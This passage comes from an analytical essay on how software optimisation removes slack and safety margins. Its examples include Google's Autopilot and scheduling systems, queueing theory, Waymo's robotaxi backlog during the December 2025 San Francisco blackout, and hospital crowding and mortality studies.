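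The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures. Statisticians can also correct for the curse with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate toward the average for its group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used this method. If the machines differ from one another about as much as the estimates err, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the average.

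To apply it, the analyst needs to know roughly how large the errors are. A data centre can learn this by comparing thousands of predictions with what happened, but an organisation that has never crossed its safety boundary has no such record.

### How a better forecast removes stock

Forecasting software can remove slack even when it makes no mistakes. Shops and factories hold safety stock in case demand exceeds the forecast while they wait for a delivery. The textbook formula for the amount is

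stock = z × σ × √L

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily forecast error, L is the number of days a delivery takes, and z depends on how often the planner will accept running out. A z of 2.33 means no shortage in 99% of delivery cycles. The formula uses the square root of L because errors on different days partly cancel.

If σ is 100 units a day and delivery takes 4 days, the planner holds 2.33 × 100 × √4 = 466 units of safety stock. If new software halves the forecast error, the stock falls to 233 units. The stated service level is still 99%, which is correct for the risk included in the formula.

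Now suppose that average demand is 200 units a day and the supplier stops for two days. The old stock covers the expected demand of about 400 units, while the new stock lasts about 28 hours. Demand varies, so even the old stock could run out. If the planner reorders when stock falls to the safety stock plus four days' expected demand, the change cuts the chance of getting through a two-day delay from about 61% to about 9%.

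Nobody decided to give up this protection, because nobody had decided to have it. It was a by-product of poor forecasting. A planner who wants to keep it can use a longer formula that counts late deliveries too:

stock = z × √(L × σ² + d² × s²)

Here d is average daily demand and s is the standard deviation of the delivery time. If s is one day, the planner needs 659 units with the old forecasts and 521 with the new ones, a reduction of 21% instead of 50%. But the planner has to estimate s from past deliveries. If the supplier was punctual in every recorded delivery, the estimate is zero and the longer formula gives the same answer as the short one.

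### Autopilot cut both slack and failures

Google has published unusually detailed measurements of how slack changes when software takes over from people. Each program in its data centres has a memory limit. Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines, reserves that much memory for the program, which can crash if it exceeds the limit. Engineers used to set these limits by hand, and they asked for far more memory than they needed because the excess mostly just wasted money, while too low a limit could crash their service.

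Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe the software that Google built to set the limits automatically. One version takes a high percentile or the peak of recent use and adds a safety margin, usually 10 to 15%. A machine-learning version tries every possible limit and picks the one with the lowest value of

w₁ × (recent readings above the limit) + w₂ × (recent readings below it) + w₃ × (1 if the limit changes, otherwise 0)

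and then adds a margin. The first term represents the harm to users when a job runs short. The second represents the machines and electricity that unused memory ties up, and the third the disruption of moving jobs around. The goal therefore puts a price on running out as well as on slack.

Rzadca and colleagues compared 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each way of setting the memory limit. A job consists of many copies of a program, called tasks. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but lets it exceed a soft one while the machine has memory to spare. Slack here is the share of the requested memory that the job doesn't use. A day counts as serious if a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever is more.

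| How the limit was set | Average slack | Memory failures per task per day | Serious days |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, recent use plus margin | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

Both versions of Autopilot left less slack than the engineers did and had fewer failures. Google also followed 500 jobs as they moved to Autopilot. Their average slack fell from 75% to 20%, which freed the memory of 1,708 machines. Summed across the jobs, days with a memory failure fell from 348 in the month before the move to 48 in the month after.

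This is strong evidence that less slack doesn't always mean more failures. Much of the engineers' slack was in the wrong place. They changed limits only 334 times in a month across 10,000 jobs, or once every two and a half years per job, while the jobs' needs kept changing. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times more often. One job with a hand-set limit developed a memory leak and began to fail at about 17:30, and the engineer on call didn't manage to raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it in time to prevent the failures. In the stock formula, Autopilot shortened L, so a smaller reserve gives the same protection because the response is faster.

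The comparison is not a controlled experiment, and engineers may have kept manual limits for the most awkward jobs. Autopilot also switches jobs to soft limits, which alone could reduce failures, and almost all of the 500 jobs had hard limits before they moved to Autopilot. But soft limits can't explain the whole difference in failures, because jobs with hand-set soft limits had twice the slack of the machine-learning group and still failed more often.

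The two automated versions do show a trade-off. The machine-learning version cut average slack to 23%, from 31% with the simpler version, but its failure rate was more than six times higher. Rzadca and colleagues say this was intended, because the software lets a job fail occasionally if the job can tolerate it, and there were fewer days with serious failures. Among jobs with little slack, however, the machine-learning version had more failures than either the simpler version or hand-set soft limits. Autopilot seems to have first removed slack that served no purpose, and then some that was preventing failures.

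Jobs tolerate these failures because Google keeps slack elsewhere. When one task dies, the job's other tasks take over its traffic. If a whole job fails in one cluster of machines, the traffic goes to other clusters, which "should have enough capacity to handle the surge". The published figures cover ordinary months, so they don't measure what happens when many jobs need that capacity at once. Raising a limit can also force Borg to evict less important tasks, which may then displace others on the machines they move to. Google had earlier reduced the number of priority levels to shorten these chains of evictions.

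### Selling the same capacity twice

Even perfectly chosen limits leave slack, because the jobs on a machine rarely all peak at once. Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Take it to the Limit*, found that the jobs' individual peaks typically added up to almost 50% more than the machine's overall peak. Google uses this gap by overcommitting its machines, which means promising jobs more capacity than the machines have, much as airlines sell more tickets than seats.

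Bashir and colleagues ran a month-long experiment on about 24,000 machines. Half used Google's existing rule, which overcommits according to the jobs' limits. The other half used software that predicts each machine's peak use. It uses the larger of two predictions, one based on the average and variability of the machine's total use and the other on high percentiles of each job's use. The existing rule created over 10% extra usable processor capacity, and the predictive software created over 16%.

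Under the new rule, tasks' 90th-percentile wait for a processor was also 5% shorter. The average machine was busier, but the busiest machines were less busy because the software steered work away from them. Because this was an experiment and didn't depend on which engineers opted in, it is stronger evidence than the Autopilot comparison that better information can reduce both slack and problems.

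Google's researchers tuned the software to match the risk of the old rule and took the benefit as savings. When service also improved, they suggested tuning the software further to bring service back to its old level and save more. Extra work had already moved onto the machines, and Bashir and colleagues expect data centres to buy fewer machines as a result. This is sensible management, but it is also a clear case of Rasmussen's cost gradient, since a gain in safety became room for further savings.

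Overcommitment relies on jobs peaking at different times. For 100 jobs that each use one unit on average, with a standard deviation of half a unit, a peak three standard deviations above the average total is 115 units if the jobs vary independently and 250 if they all rise and fall together. Google's software measures the total load on each machine, so its measurements reflect jobs that have recently risen and fallen together. But it uses only the last ten hours of data, which may not include an event that makes every job busy at once.

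### AI that writes the scheduling rules

Newer systems at Google try to reduce the gaps between jobs. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) uses machine learning to predict how long each virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents, will run. If the virtual machines sharing a physical machine finish at about the same time, the whole physical machine becomes free. Even if the software mistakes a long-running virtual machine for a short one only 1% of the time, after 70 placements on one physical machine the chance that at least one long-running virtual machine is blocking it is just over 50% (1 − 0.99^70).

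Ling and colleagues use software that repeatedly updates its prediction of how long a virtual machine will keep running. In one case, it predicts 0.2 days when the machine starts, another 4 days if the machine is still running after a day, and another 10 if it is still running after a week. In production, the share of empty physical machines rose by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points.

Here the optimiser created a useful kind of slack. Ten machines that are each 90% full have as much free capacity as nine full machines and one empty one, but only the empty one can take a very large job or receive a security update without disturbing anybody. Google can also switch empty machines to low power or move them to other work, so its managers decide how much of the gain to keep in reserve.

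Google's engineers also built the prediction model into Borg itself to avoid a new dependency. Such models commonly run on separate servers, but Borg would have managed those servers while relying on them for predictions. A failure there could have cascaded into the scheduler, according to Worah and Maas (2025) in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*.

AI now writes scheduling rules as well. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the next round starts from the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found this way had been running for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The rule reduces stranded capacity, such as idle processors on a machine whose memory is full. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run a job, so it can't directly overload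 a machine. Google also tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, which is a good defence against the optimiser's curse.

Stranded capacity may be useful. Borg lets tasks use more processor time than their limits allow when a machine isn't busy, so idle processors give neighbouring jobs some room for a sudden burst. Losing 0.7% of that room probably matters little by itself. The risk comes from removing capacity many times, with each test relying on past workloads that may not include a serious surge.

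Repeated optimisation is becoming easier. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an improvement to cache management, which decides what data to keep close at hand, that took two days instead of months of human effort. FM Logistic used the AlphaEvolve agent to improve its routing efficiency by 10.4% over solutions it had already optimised heavily. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced that all Google Cloud customers could now use it. The customer supplies an existing algorithm and a set of goals, and the agent searches for a better one. Whether a hospital or warehouse keeps its reserves will then depend on whether someone included them in the goals.

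### People as reserve capacity

A person who can take over when a machine fails is also slack, because normal work no longer uses their skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this slack tends to shrink in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be out of practice when an emergency comes. The emergency is also likely to need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

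Bainbridge pointed out that operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which they build by running it and can't assemble in a few seconds. Watching is a poor substitute, because people struggle to stay alert for more than about half an hour when little happens. She warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors won't have. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

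This loss doesn't show up in staffing figures. A control room with four operators before and after automation appears to have kept its reserve. At Google, one service that moved to Autopilot went from three alarms a week to fewer than one. The change improved reliability and the engineers' working lives, but it also gave them less practice in handling trouble.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the effect could appear quickly. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres still did some examinations without it, and the researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors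 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the original rate. If lost skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for at least some of it, so a partial loss of skill and a change in workload or patients both remain possible. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but didn't test the doctors' skill directly or follow them long enough to see whether it recovered.

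The result is a good reason to run a randomised study, but it is weak evidence that AI had reduced the doctors' ability in three months. Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on this result. Programmers who mostly check AI-written code may face the same problem.

### Which gradient software changes

Greasing a jackscrew less often was cheaper for Alaska Airlines and easier for its mechanics, so Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients pointed the same way.

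At Google, the pressure to save effort worked against the pressure to save memory. Changing a memory limit took an engineer about half an hour, while asking for too much memory at the start took no extra time, so the easy way to work left a large margin. Google charged its teams for the memory they reserved, but this had only a limited effect. Rzadca and colleagues explain that teams often don't make possible savings because "the effort or risk required to do so manually is too high".

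Software mainly strengthens the cost gradient. Where slack survived because removing it was tedious, software does this by taking away the effort. Optimisation should therefore change more in an organisation that kept its reserves because nobody had time to cut them than in one that had already cut them by hand.

The same software can also move a system away from a limit, as Autopilot did when it gave more memory to jobs that were about to run out. It could do this because its goal penalised running short and because memory shortages are common enough to supply plenty of data. A two-day stoppage at a supplier or a surge across every data centre is rare, so it contributes little or nothing to the data, even if it would do enormous damage. An optimiser can thus reduce everyday failures, and so improve its record, while using up the reserve for rare ones.

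Software can also move the operating point further at once, because a new scheduling rule can change every machine in a single update, while thousands of engineers setting their own limits make small, separate changes. Google releases new versions of Autopilot one cluster at a time and can reverse the change if something looks wrong. The several hours it waits between clusters are also slack, which a company in a hurry could remove.

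## Waiting time near full use: robotaxis and hospital wards

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the effect of removing spare capacity depends on how much was spare to begin with. If software removes a tenth of the capacity of a system that is half idle, people are served almost as quickly as before. If the system was 95% busy, the same loss means that people arrive faster than they can be served, and the queue keeps growing until arrivals are cut.

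### Why delays rise so steeply

Consider a clerk who serves people one at a time in order of arrival. People arrive at random, and the time each one needs varies at random around an average of S minutes. (Strictly, the service times are exponential, which means that the time a job has already taken gives no clue to how much longer it will take.) Let W be the average time a person spends there, including being served, and N the average number of people present. A new arrival has to wait for the N people ahead and then needs S minutes of the clerk's time, so

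W = N × S + S

N also depends on W, because the number of people present equals the arrival rate times how long each one stays. If two people arrive every minute and each stays five minutes, ten are present. The arrival rate times S is the utilisation, ρ, so N × S equals ρ × W. The first equation then becomes W = ρW + S, which gives

W = S / (1 − ρ)

Including the wait, a one-minute job takes 5 minutes at 80% utilisation, 10 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 99%. This time is inversely proportional to spare capacity (1 − ρ, where ρ is utilisation), so halving spare capacity doubles the time.

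The same formula shows how lost slack magnifies a small disturbance. Suppose that 5% more one-minute jobs start to arrive:

| Utilisation before | Average time before | Average time with 5% more jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 96% | 25 minutes | grows without limit |

These are long-run averages, and a queue near full use takes weeks to reach them, so a surge of an hour or two would lengthen waits less than the table suggests. After a short surge, slack matters mainly because it speeds recovery. If 30 one-minute jobs are waiting when arrivals return to normal, a clerk who is usually 80% busy clears the backlog in about two and a half hours, while one who is usually 99% busy needs about 50 hours.

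Variability matters as much as utilisation. The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that covers queues with other patterns of arrivals and job lengths:

average wait before service ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ) × (a² + b²) / 2 × S

Here a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and b is the same ratio for the lengths of the jobs. For the clerk's queue both are 1, and the average wait is nine minutes when the clerk is busy 90% of the time. If appointments and standard forms halve both a and b, the wait falls by three-quarters. The clerk could then be busy just over 97% of the time before the average wait rose back to nine minutes.

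Software that smooths demand can therefore remove slack without making anyone wait longer, as long as demand stays smooth. If a and b return to 1 while the clerk is 97% busy, the average wait rises to about 36 minutes.

### Large pools and shared surges

Most services have many servers, such as call-centre agents, hospital beds or computers. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review a rule for how many are enough:

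servers = R + β√R

R is the load, the number of servers that would be busy on average if nobody had to wait. The manager chooses β, and a higher β gives shorter waits. If β is 1, a load of 100 needs 110 servers and a load of 10,000 needs 10,100. Roughly one job in five has to wait in both cases, but the idle share falls from about 9% to 1%. Random ups and downs partly cancel in a large group, as in the safety-stock formula, so a load of 100 typically varies by about 10 and a load of 10,000 by about 100.

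The larger pool is more efficient as long as fluctuations in demand are independent. Suppose that each job takes a minute and a storm raises all demand by 5%. The smaller pool then has a load of 105 for its 110 servers. About half of its jobs wait, for an average of 12 seconds. The larger pool has a load of 10,500, which is 400 more than it can serve, so its backlog grows by 400 jobs a minute and reaches 24,000 after an hour.

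A new job in the larger pool would then wait about two and a half minutes, which many services could tolerate. But only 100 servers are spare once demand returns to normal, so clearing the backlog from a one-hour surge takes four hours.

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Staffing under Taylor's Law* that if all demand rises and falls together, the safety margin has to grow in proportion to the load. Real demand often lies between this extreme and the one where the square-root rule holds. They analysed calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017 and found that the margin should grow as the load to the power of about 0.6, rather than the 0.5 of the square-root rule. If a load of 100 needs 10 spare agents, a load of 10,000 would need about 160 instead of 100. The weekdays were mostly ordinary, so the estimate is of little use for judging how much spare capacity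 a rare emergency would need.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender applied queueing theory to driverless cars in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), before large fleets existed. They modelled a centre whose staff help cars remotely, and calculated that this would take far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. They also found that requests strain the staff much more when they arrive in batches than when they arrive one by one. In their model, batches arise because each car sends requests to several people at once about possible situations ahead. A power cut can produce a much larger batch, because hundreds of cars meet dark traffic lights on the same evening.

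### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the utility's timeline, reported by Smart Cities Dive, a significant outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, kept its service running. Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

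Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. The agents give advice but don't steer the car. Waymo's first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

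Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stopped at intersections to wait for them. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or return them to depots.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the emergency services as well, gives the consequences in detail:

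- At 2:20 pm the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when its field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
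- At 5:32 pm firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown. The first crew got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars that had already stopped still had to be cleared. The filing doesn't record whether the patient in the delayed ambulance was harmed.

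Just over 800 Waymo cars had entered the area, a company spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of almost two per car. News reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and officials, including those at SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, have often said that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but that figure counts stops. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. By Waymo's count, first responders moved two more by hand, but the city's records show at least four.

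Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on a second queue, its emergency hotline. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were already handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted Waymo himself. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes five texts in three hours, including one at 5:46 pm about the car blocking the fire engine.

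Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo said it delayed the suspension so that passengers already on board could reach their destinations safely.

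### How many agents would have been enough?

Waymo has published one staffing figure. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles (*Advice, not control*, 2026).

Made-up request rates can illustrate how quickly a backlog could build. Suppose 70 agents each handle one request a minute, and a blackout raises the number of requests to 105 a minute. The queue grows by 35 a minute and reaches 2,100 after an hour. With the agents handling 70 a minute, a new request would then wait half an hour.

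The real queue was probably much shorter. A stopped car normally waits for one answer at a time, and only 829 cars were in the area. Even if all of them had been waiting at once, 70 agents each handling one request a minute would have answered the last one in about 12 minutes. The 41-minute transit delay therefore needs further explanation. Requests may have taken several minutes each, the agents may have been busy with cars in other cities, or the car may have needed a person to come and move it.

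The requests may also have been answered in a bad order. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then help a car that still can't move because the car blocking it is further down the queue. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor sorting of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He presented this as speculation, but Waymo has since told the city that it created a system to put urgent problems first.

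Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how busy the agents were before the blackout, because the company hasn't published the normal rate of requests, the peak rate on 20 December or how long an answer takes. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how many agents it had per car, how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven developers of driverless vehicles, all of which refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

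Without the missing numbers, we also can't tell whether Waymo had lost slack. No published evidence shows that it cut its remote staff or used an optimiser to set staffing levels. But a growing company can use up its reserve without cutting staff. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, and three times as many cars would send about three times as many requests in the same blackout. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The square-root rule would have justified Waymo hiring agents more slowly than it added cars, because on a normal day cars in different places mostly need help at different times.

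Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer checks. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals jump. In the made-up example, handling 105 requests a minute would take about 115 agents under the square-root rule, and 45 of them would have little to do on most days. Halving the requests would let the original 70 agents cope. Reducing requests is cheaper than adding agents, but it only helps with the kind of surge Waymo has prepared for. The company says it can also bring in more agents when demand rises, but at the hearing it couldn't say how many people it had added.

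### When stopping moves the danger elsewhere

Stopping when unsure is a sensible rule for a single car on an ordinary day. It protects the passenger and anyone in the intersection, and only briefly delays the drivers behind. When hundreds of cars follow this rule at once, much of the risk moves to people outside the cars, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

Human drivers also met dark signals that evening, but only the robotaxis relied on one small group of people for answers. This made the fleet tightly coupled. A slow answer to one car delayed the others in the queue, and a stopped car could physically block the next one.

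Engineers who design automated cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a car should reach when it can't continue a trip. Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not count as one. For four years he has pushed for a minimum standard in the industry's definition.

The usual safety statistics can miss this kind of harm. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that figure is right, the cars prevent a great deal of suffering, but crash statistics don't count a patient who dies because a stopped car delayed an ambulance. An optimiser that only minimised crashes would not be rewarded for keeping the road clear.

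Making the cars more decisive moves some of the risk back to the intersection, and rushing the remote agents could do the same. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Choosing the best balance would require knowing the crash risk of an unconfirmed crossing and the harm done by each minute of blocked road, and neither number is public.

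Waymo's cars have blocked streets again since the changes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor wrote that cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" after the Independence Day fireworks. He blamed heavy traffic and crowds and didn't mention a backlog of requests, so more agents might not have helped. On 18 November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it stopped the service at 4 am, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping before the storms is close to what Koopman recommended.

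### Deaths on crowded wards

A hospital can't suspend its service so easily. It has to admit emergency patients even when it is nearly full, and they share doctors and nurses with the other patients. Overload can therefore lead to worse care as well as longer waits.

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, argue that hospitals draw on several buffers before patients suffer. Planners typically aim for average occupancy of 85 to 90%, which leaves some beds free. Managers can ask for overtime, hire temporary staff or cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses work harder and prioritize the sickest patients. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress makes mistakes more likely. Kuntz and colleagues therefore expected crowding to have little effect on deaths up to a tipping point, and a rapidly growing effect beyond it.

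They tested this with German hospital records from 2004 and 2005, covering 82,280 patients in 83 hospitals. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia, bleeding in the digestive tract or a broken hip. For each of the first seven full days after admission, they estimated how a patient's chance of dying depended on the highest occupancy the patient's department had reached so far during the stay. They estimated the tipping point at 92.5% occupancy.

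About 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above that level. Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of the sample's 4,247 deaths to high occupancy, which is one in 55 of all deaths and one in seven of the deaths among patients exposed to it. Unlike the robotaxi case, the study links a shortage of slack directly to deaths, though only through a statistical comparison.

Crowding could raise a hospital's measured death rate without causing any deaths, because doctors may send the healthiest patients home early when beds run short. If 5 of 100 patients will die whatever happens, and doctors discharge 20 of the others, the death rate among those who remain is 5 in 80, or 6.25%. Compared with the original 5%, that looks like a 25% increase in risk. Kuntz and colleagues allowed for early discharge in their statistical models.

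They also adjusted for age, other illnesses, the month, the day of the week and lasting differences between departments. These adjustments can't rule out every other explanation. A bad week of influenza, for example, could fill a ward with patients who are sicker than their records show. Because hospitals don't become crowded at random, the result is good evidence of a link between crowding and deaths, but weaker evidence that crowding caused all 78 deaths.

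Earlier studies cited by Kuntz and colleagues also had mixed results. One study of heart and chest patients in an American hospital found no significant effect of bed occupancy on deaths. Another, of 39 Michigan hospitals, found a higher risk for patients admitted on the busiest third of days. A tipping point could explain the difference, because a study with few very crowded days would miss most of the effect.

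### Does one threshold fit every hospital?

The 92.5% figure is a percentage of the number of patients a department had on its busiest night. Kuntz and colleagues used that number as the department's capacity because they couldn't get reliable counts of staffed beds for each department. If a department with 50 beds never had more than 40 patients at midnight, its tipping point would be 37 patients, or 74% of its beds. The researchers also assumed that the line relating occupancy to risk bends at exactly one point, so their model would produce a tipping point even if the real risk rose along a smooth curve, as waiting time does in the clerk's queue.

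A later study suggests that the threshold varies widely between hospitals. In 2022, University of Basel researchers published an analysis of more than 1.1 million cases from 102 Swiss hospitals, which Niggli summarises for the university in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*. The occupancy level above which the risk of death increased ranged from 42.1% in one hospital to 95.9% in another. One day above the threshold raised a patient's risk of dying within 14 days by about 2%, and three days raised it by 4.9%. If 20 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, three days above the threshold would add about one death.

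Smaller hospitals generally had lower thresholds, as expected from the square-root rule. With β at 1, a unit averaging 9 patients needs 12 beds and runs at 75% occupancy, while a hospital averaging 400 needs 420 beds and runs at 95%. But a hospital at 42% occupancy has more than half its beds free, so a shortage of beds can't explain the extra deaths there. The Basel researchers point out that the number of doctors and nurses stays fairly constant while the number of patients varies. A ward can therefore run out of staff time long before it runs out of beds.

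Some of the range may also be due to chance. The Swiss data average about 11,000 cases per hospital, and few of those patients died. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that it would take more than 85,000 patients to detect a rise in mortality from 5% to 5.5% when 15% of patients experience high occupancy. A single hospital could therefore cross its threshold regularly for years without being able to detect the effect in its own death rate.

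Both groups of researchers recommend sharing capacity between hospitals. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling nearby hospitals would have prevented about a third of the deaths they attribute to crowding. Pooling works when one hospital is busy while its neighbours are not. In an epidemic they all fill up together, and if they had closed beds because pooling made them more efficient, they would have less room for the extra patients than they had as separate hospitals.

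A program that assigns beds would need a different occupancy limit for each hospital. If it aimed for 90% everywhere, little would change at a large Swiss hospital that already averages 90%, but a small one that averages 60% would have 50% more patients, probably with about the same number of nurses.

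## How lost buffers tie separate units together: a full hospital and an airline

When a hospital's intensive care unit is full, staff can keep a new patient in the emergency department or the recovery room for a while. Empty places there act as buffers that can stop crowding in one unit from affecting the rest of the hospital. Cook and Rasmussen studied what happens when those places fill up too, a situation they called "going solid".

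The term is slang from nuclear power. A boiler is easy to control while it holds both liquid water and steam. Steam compresses, so the pressure rises gently when the water warms and expands. Once liquid fills the whole boiler, no steam is left to compress, and a slight warming makes the pressure jump. The boiler is then much harder to control, even though its walls and valves haven't changed.

### Four patients and a late relative

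In one large American hospital, a routine operation on patient A was nearly over when a nurse called the recovery room to say the patient was coming. The recovery room was full. Patient B was there waiting for a bed in intensive care. Patient C was in an intensive-care bed but was well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed that C needed was occupied by patient D, who was ready to go home but was waiting for a family member, whose late arrival was therefore holding up an operating room.

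A free place in any of the three units would have stopped the delay from spreading. If the ward, intensive care and the recovery room were each full half the time, independently of one another, all three would be full at once about 13% of the time (0.5³). If each were full 90% of the time, the figure would be 73% (0.9³). The real figure would probably be higher, because a full ward makes intensive care fill up, and then the recovery room.

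The hospital had become tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, without anyone redesigning it. Nurses and administrators coped by pairing each new operation with a patient they expected to leave at about the same time. Senior managers began making decisions about individual beds and transfers. The hospital stayed full for about five weeks.

Pairing fails when the expected bed doesn't become free. In another case that Cook and Rasmussen describe, a surgical team anaesthetised a patient who would need intensive care after the operation, expecting a bed there because another patient was due to leave. The other patient got worse and had to stay, so the team cancelled the operation after anaesthetising its patient. Starting before the bed was available had become routine.

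Cook and Rasmussen argue that going solid makes accidents more likely, and harder to foresee and recover from, though they don't think it causes accidents directly. Their cases show convincingly how trouble spreads between units, but two cases can't show how often patients are harmed. The German study of crowded wards is better evidence of harm, although it didn't examine how the harm happened.

### Why a solid hospital stays solid

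In a full hospital, a unit that gives up a bed may not get one back when it needs it. Intensive-care staff may therefore keep a patient who is ready for the ward, to hold the bed for someone having a planned operation. Other staff say that an empty bed is being cleaned, or exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses. They are often protecting their own patients, but every hidden bed makes the shortage worse and gives other units more reason to hide theirs. For example, a hospital with 10 free beds would look full if 10 of its 20 wards each hid one.

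Being solid may also improve a hospital's finances by spreading its fixed costs over more patients, as long as it avoids expensive failures. Cook and Rasmussen cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system operates at its capacity because people use each improvement to do more.

They expected this to happen with information technology, which its supporters hoped would make hospitals safer. If a hospital seems safer, its marginal boundary may creep outwards and cancel the gain. They also warned that computer systems tie units together and can stop staff from adapting to local conditions, as some medicine-scanning systems had done.

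### What AI bed management has achieved

Many hospitals now manage beds from a command centre, a room where staff from different departments work together, using screens that show the state of the whole hospital. Some add software that predicts when patients will leave or suggests where to put them.

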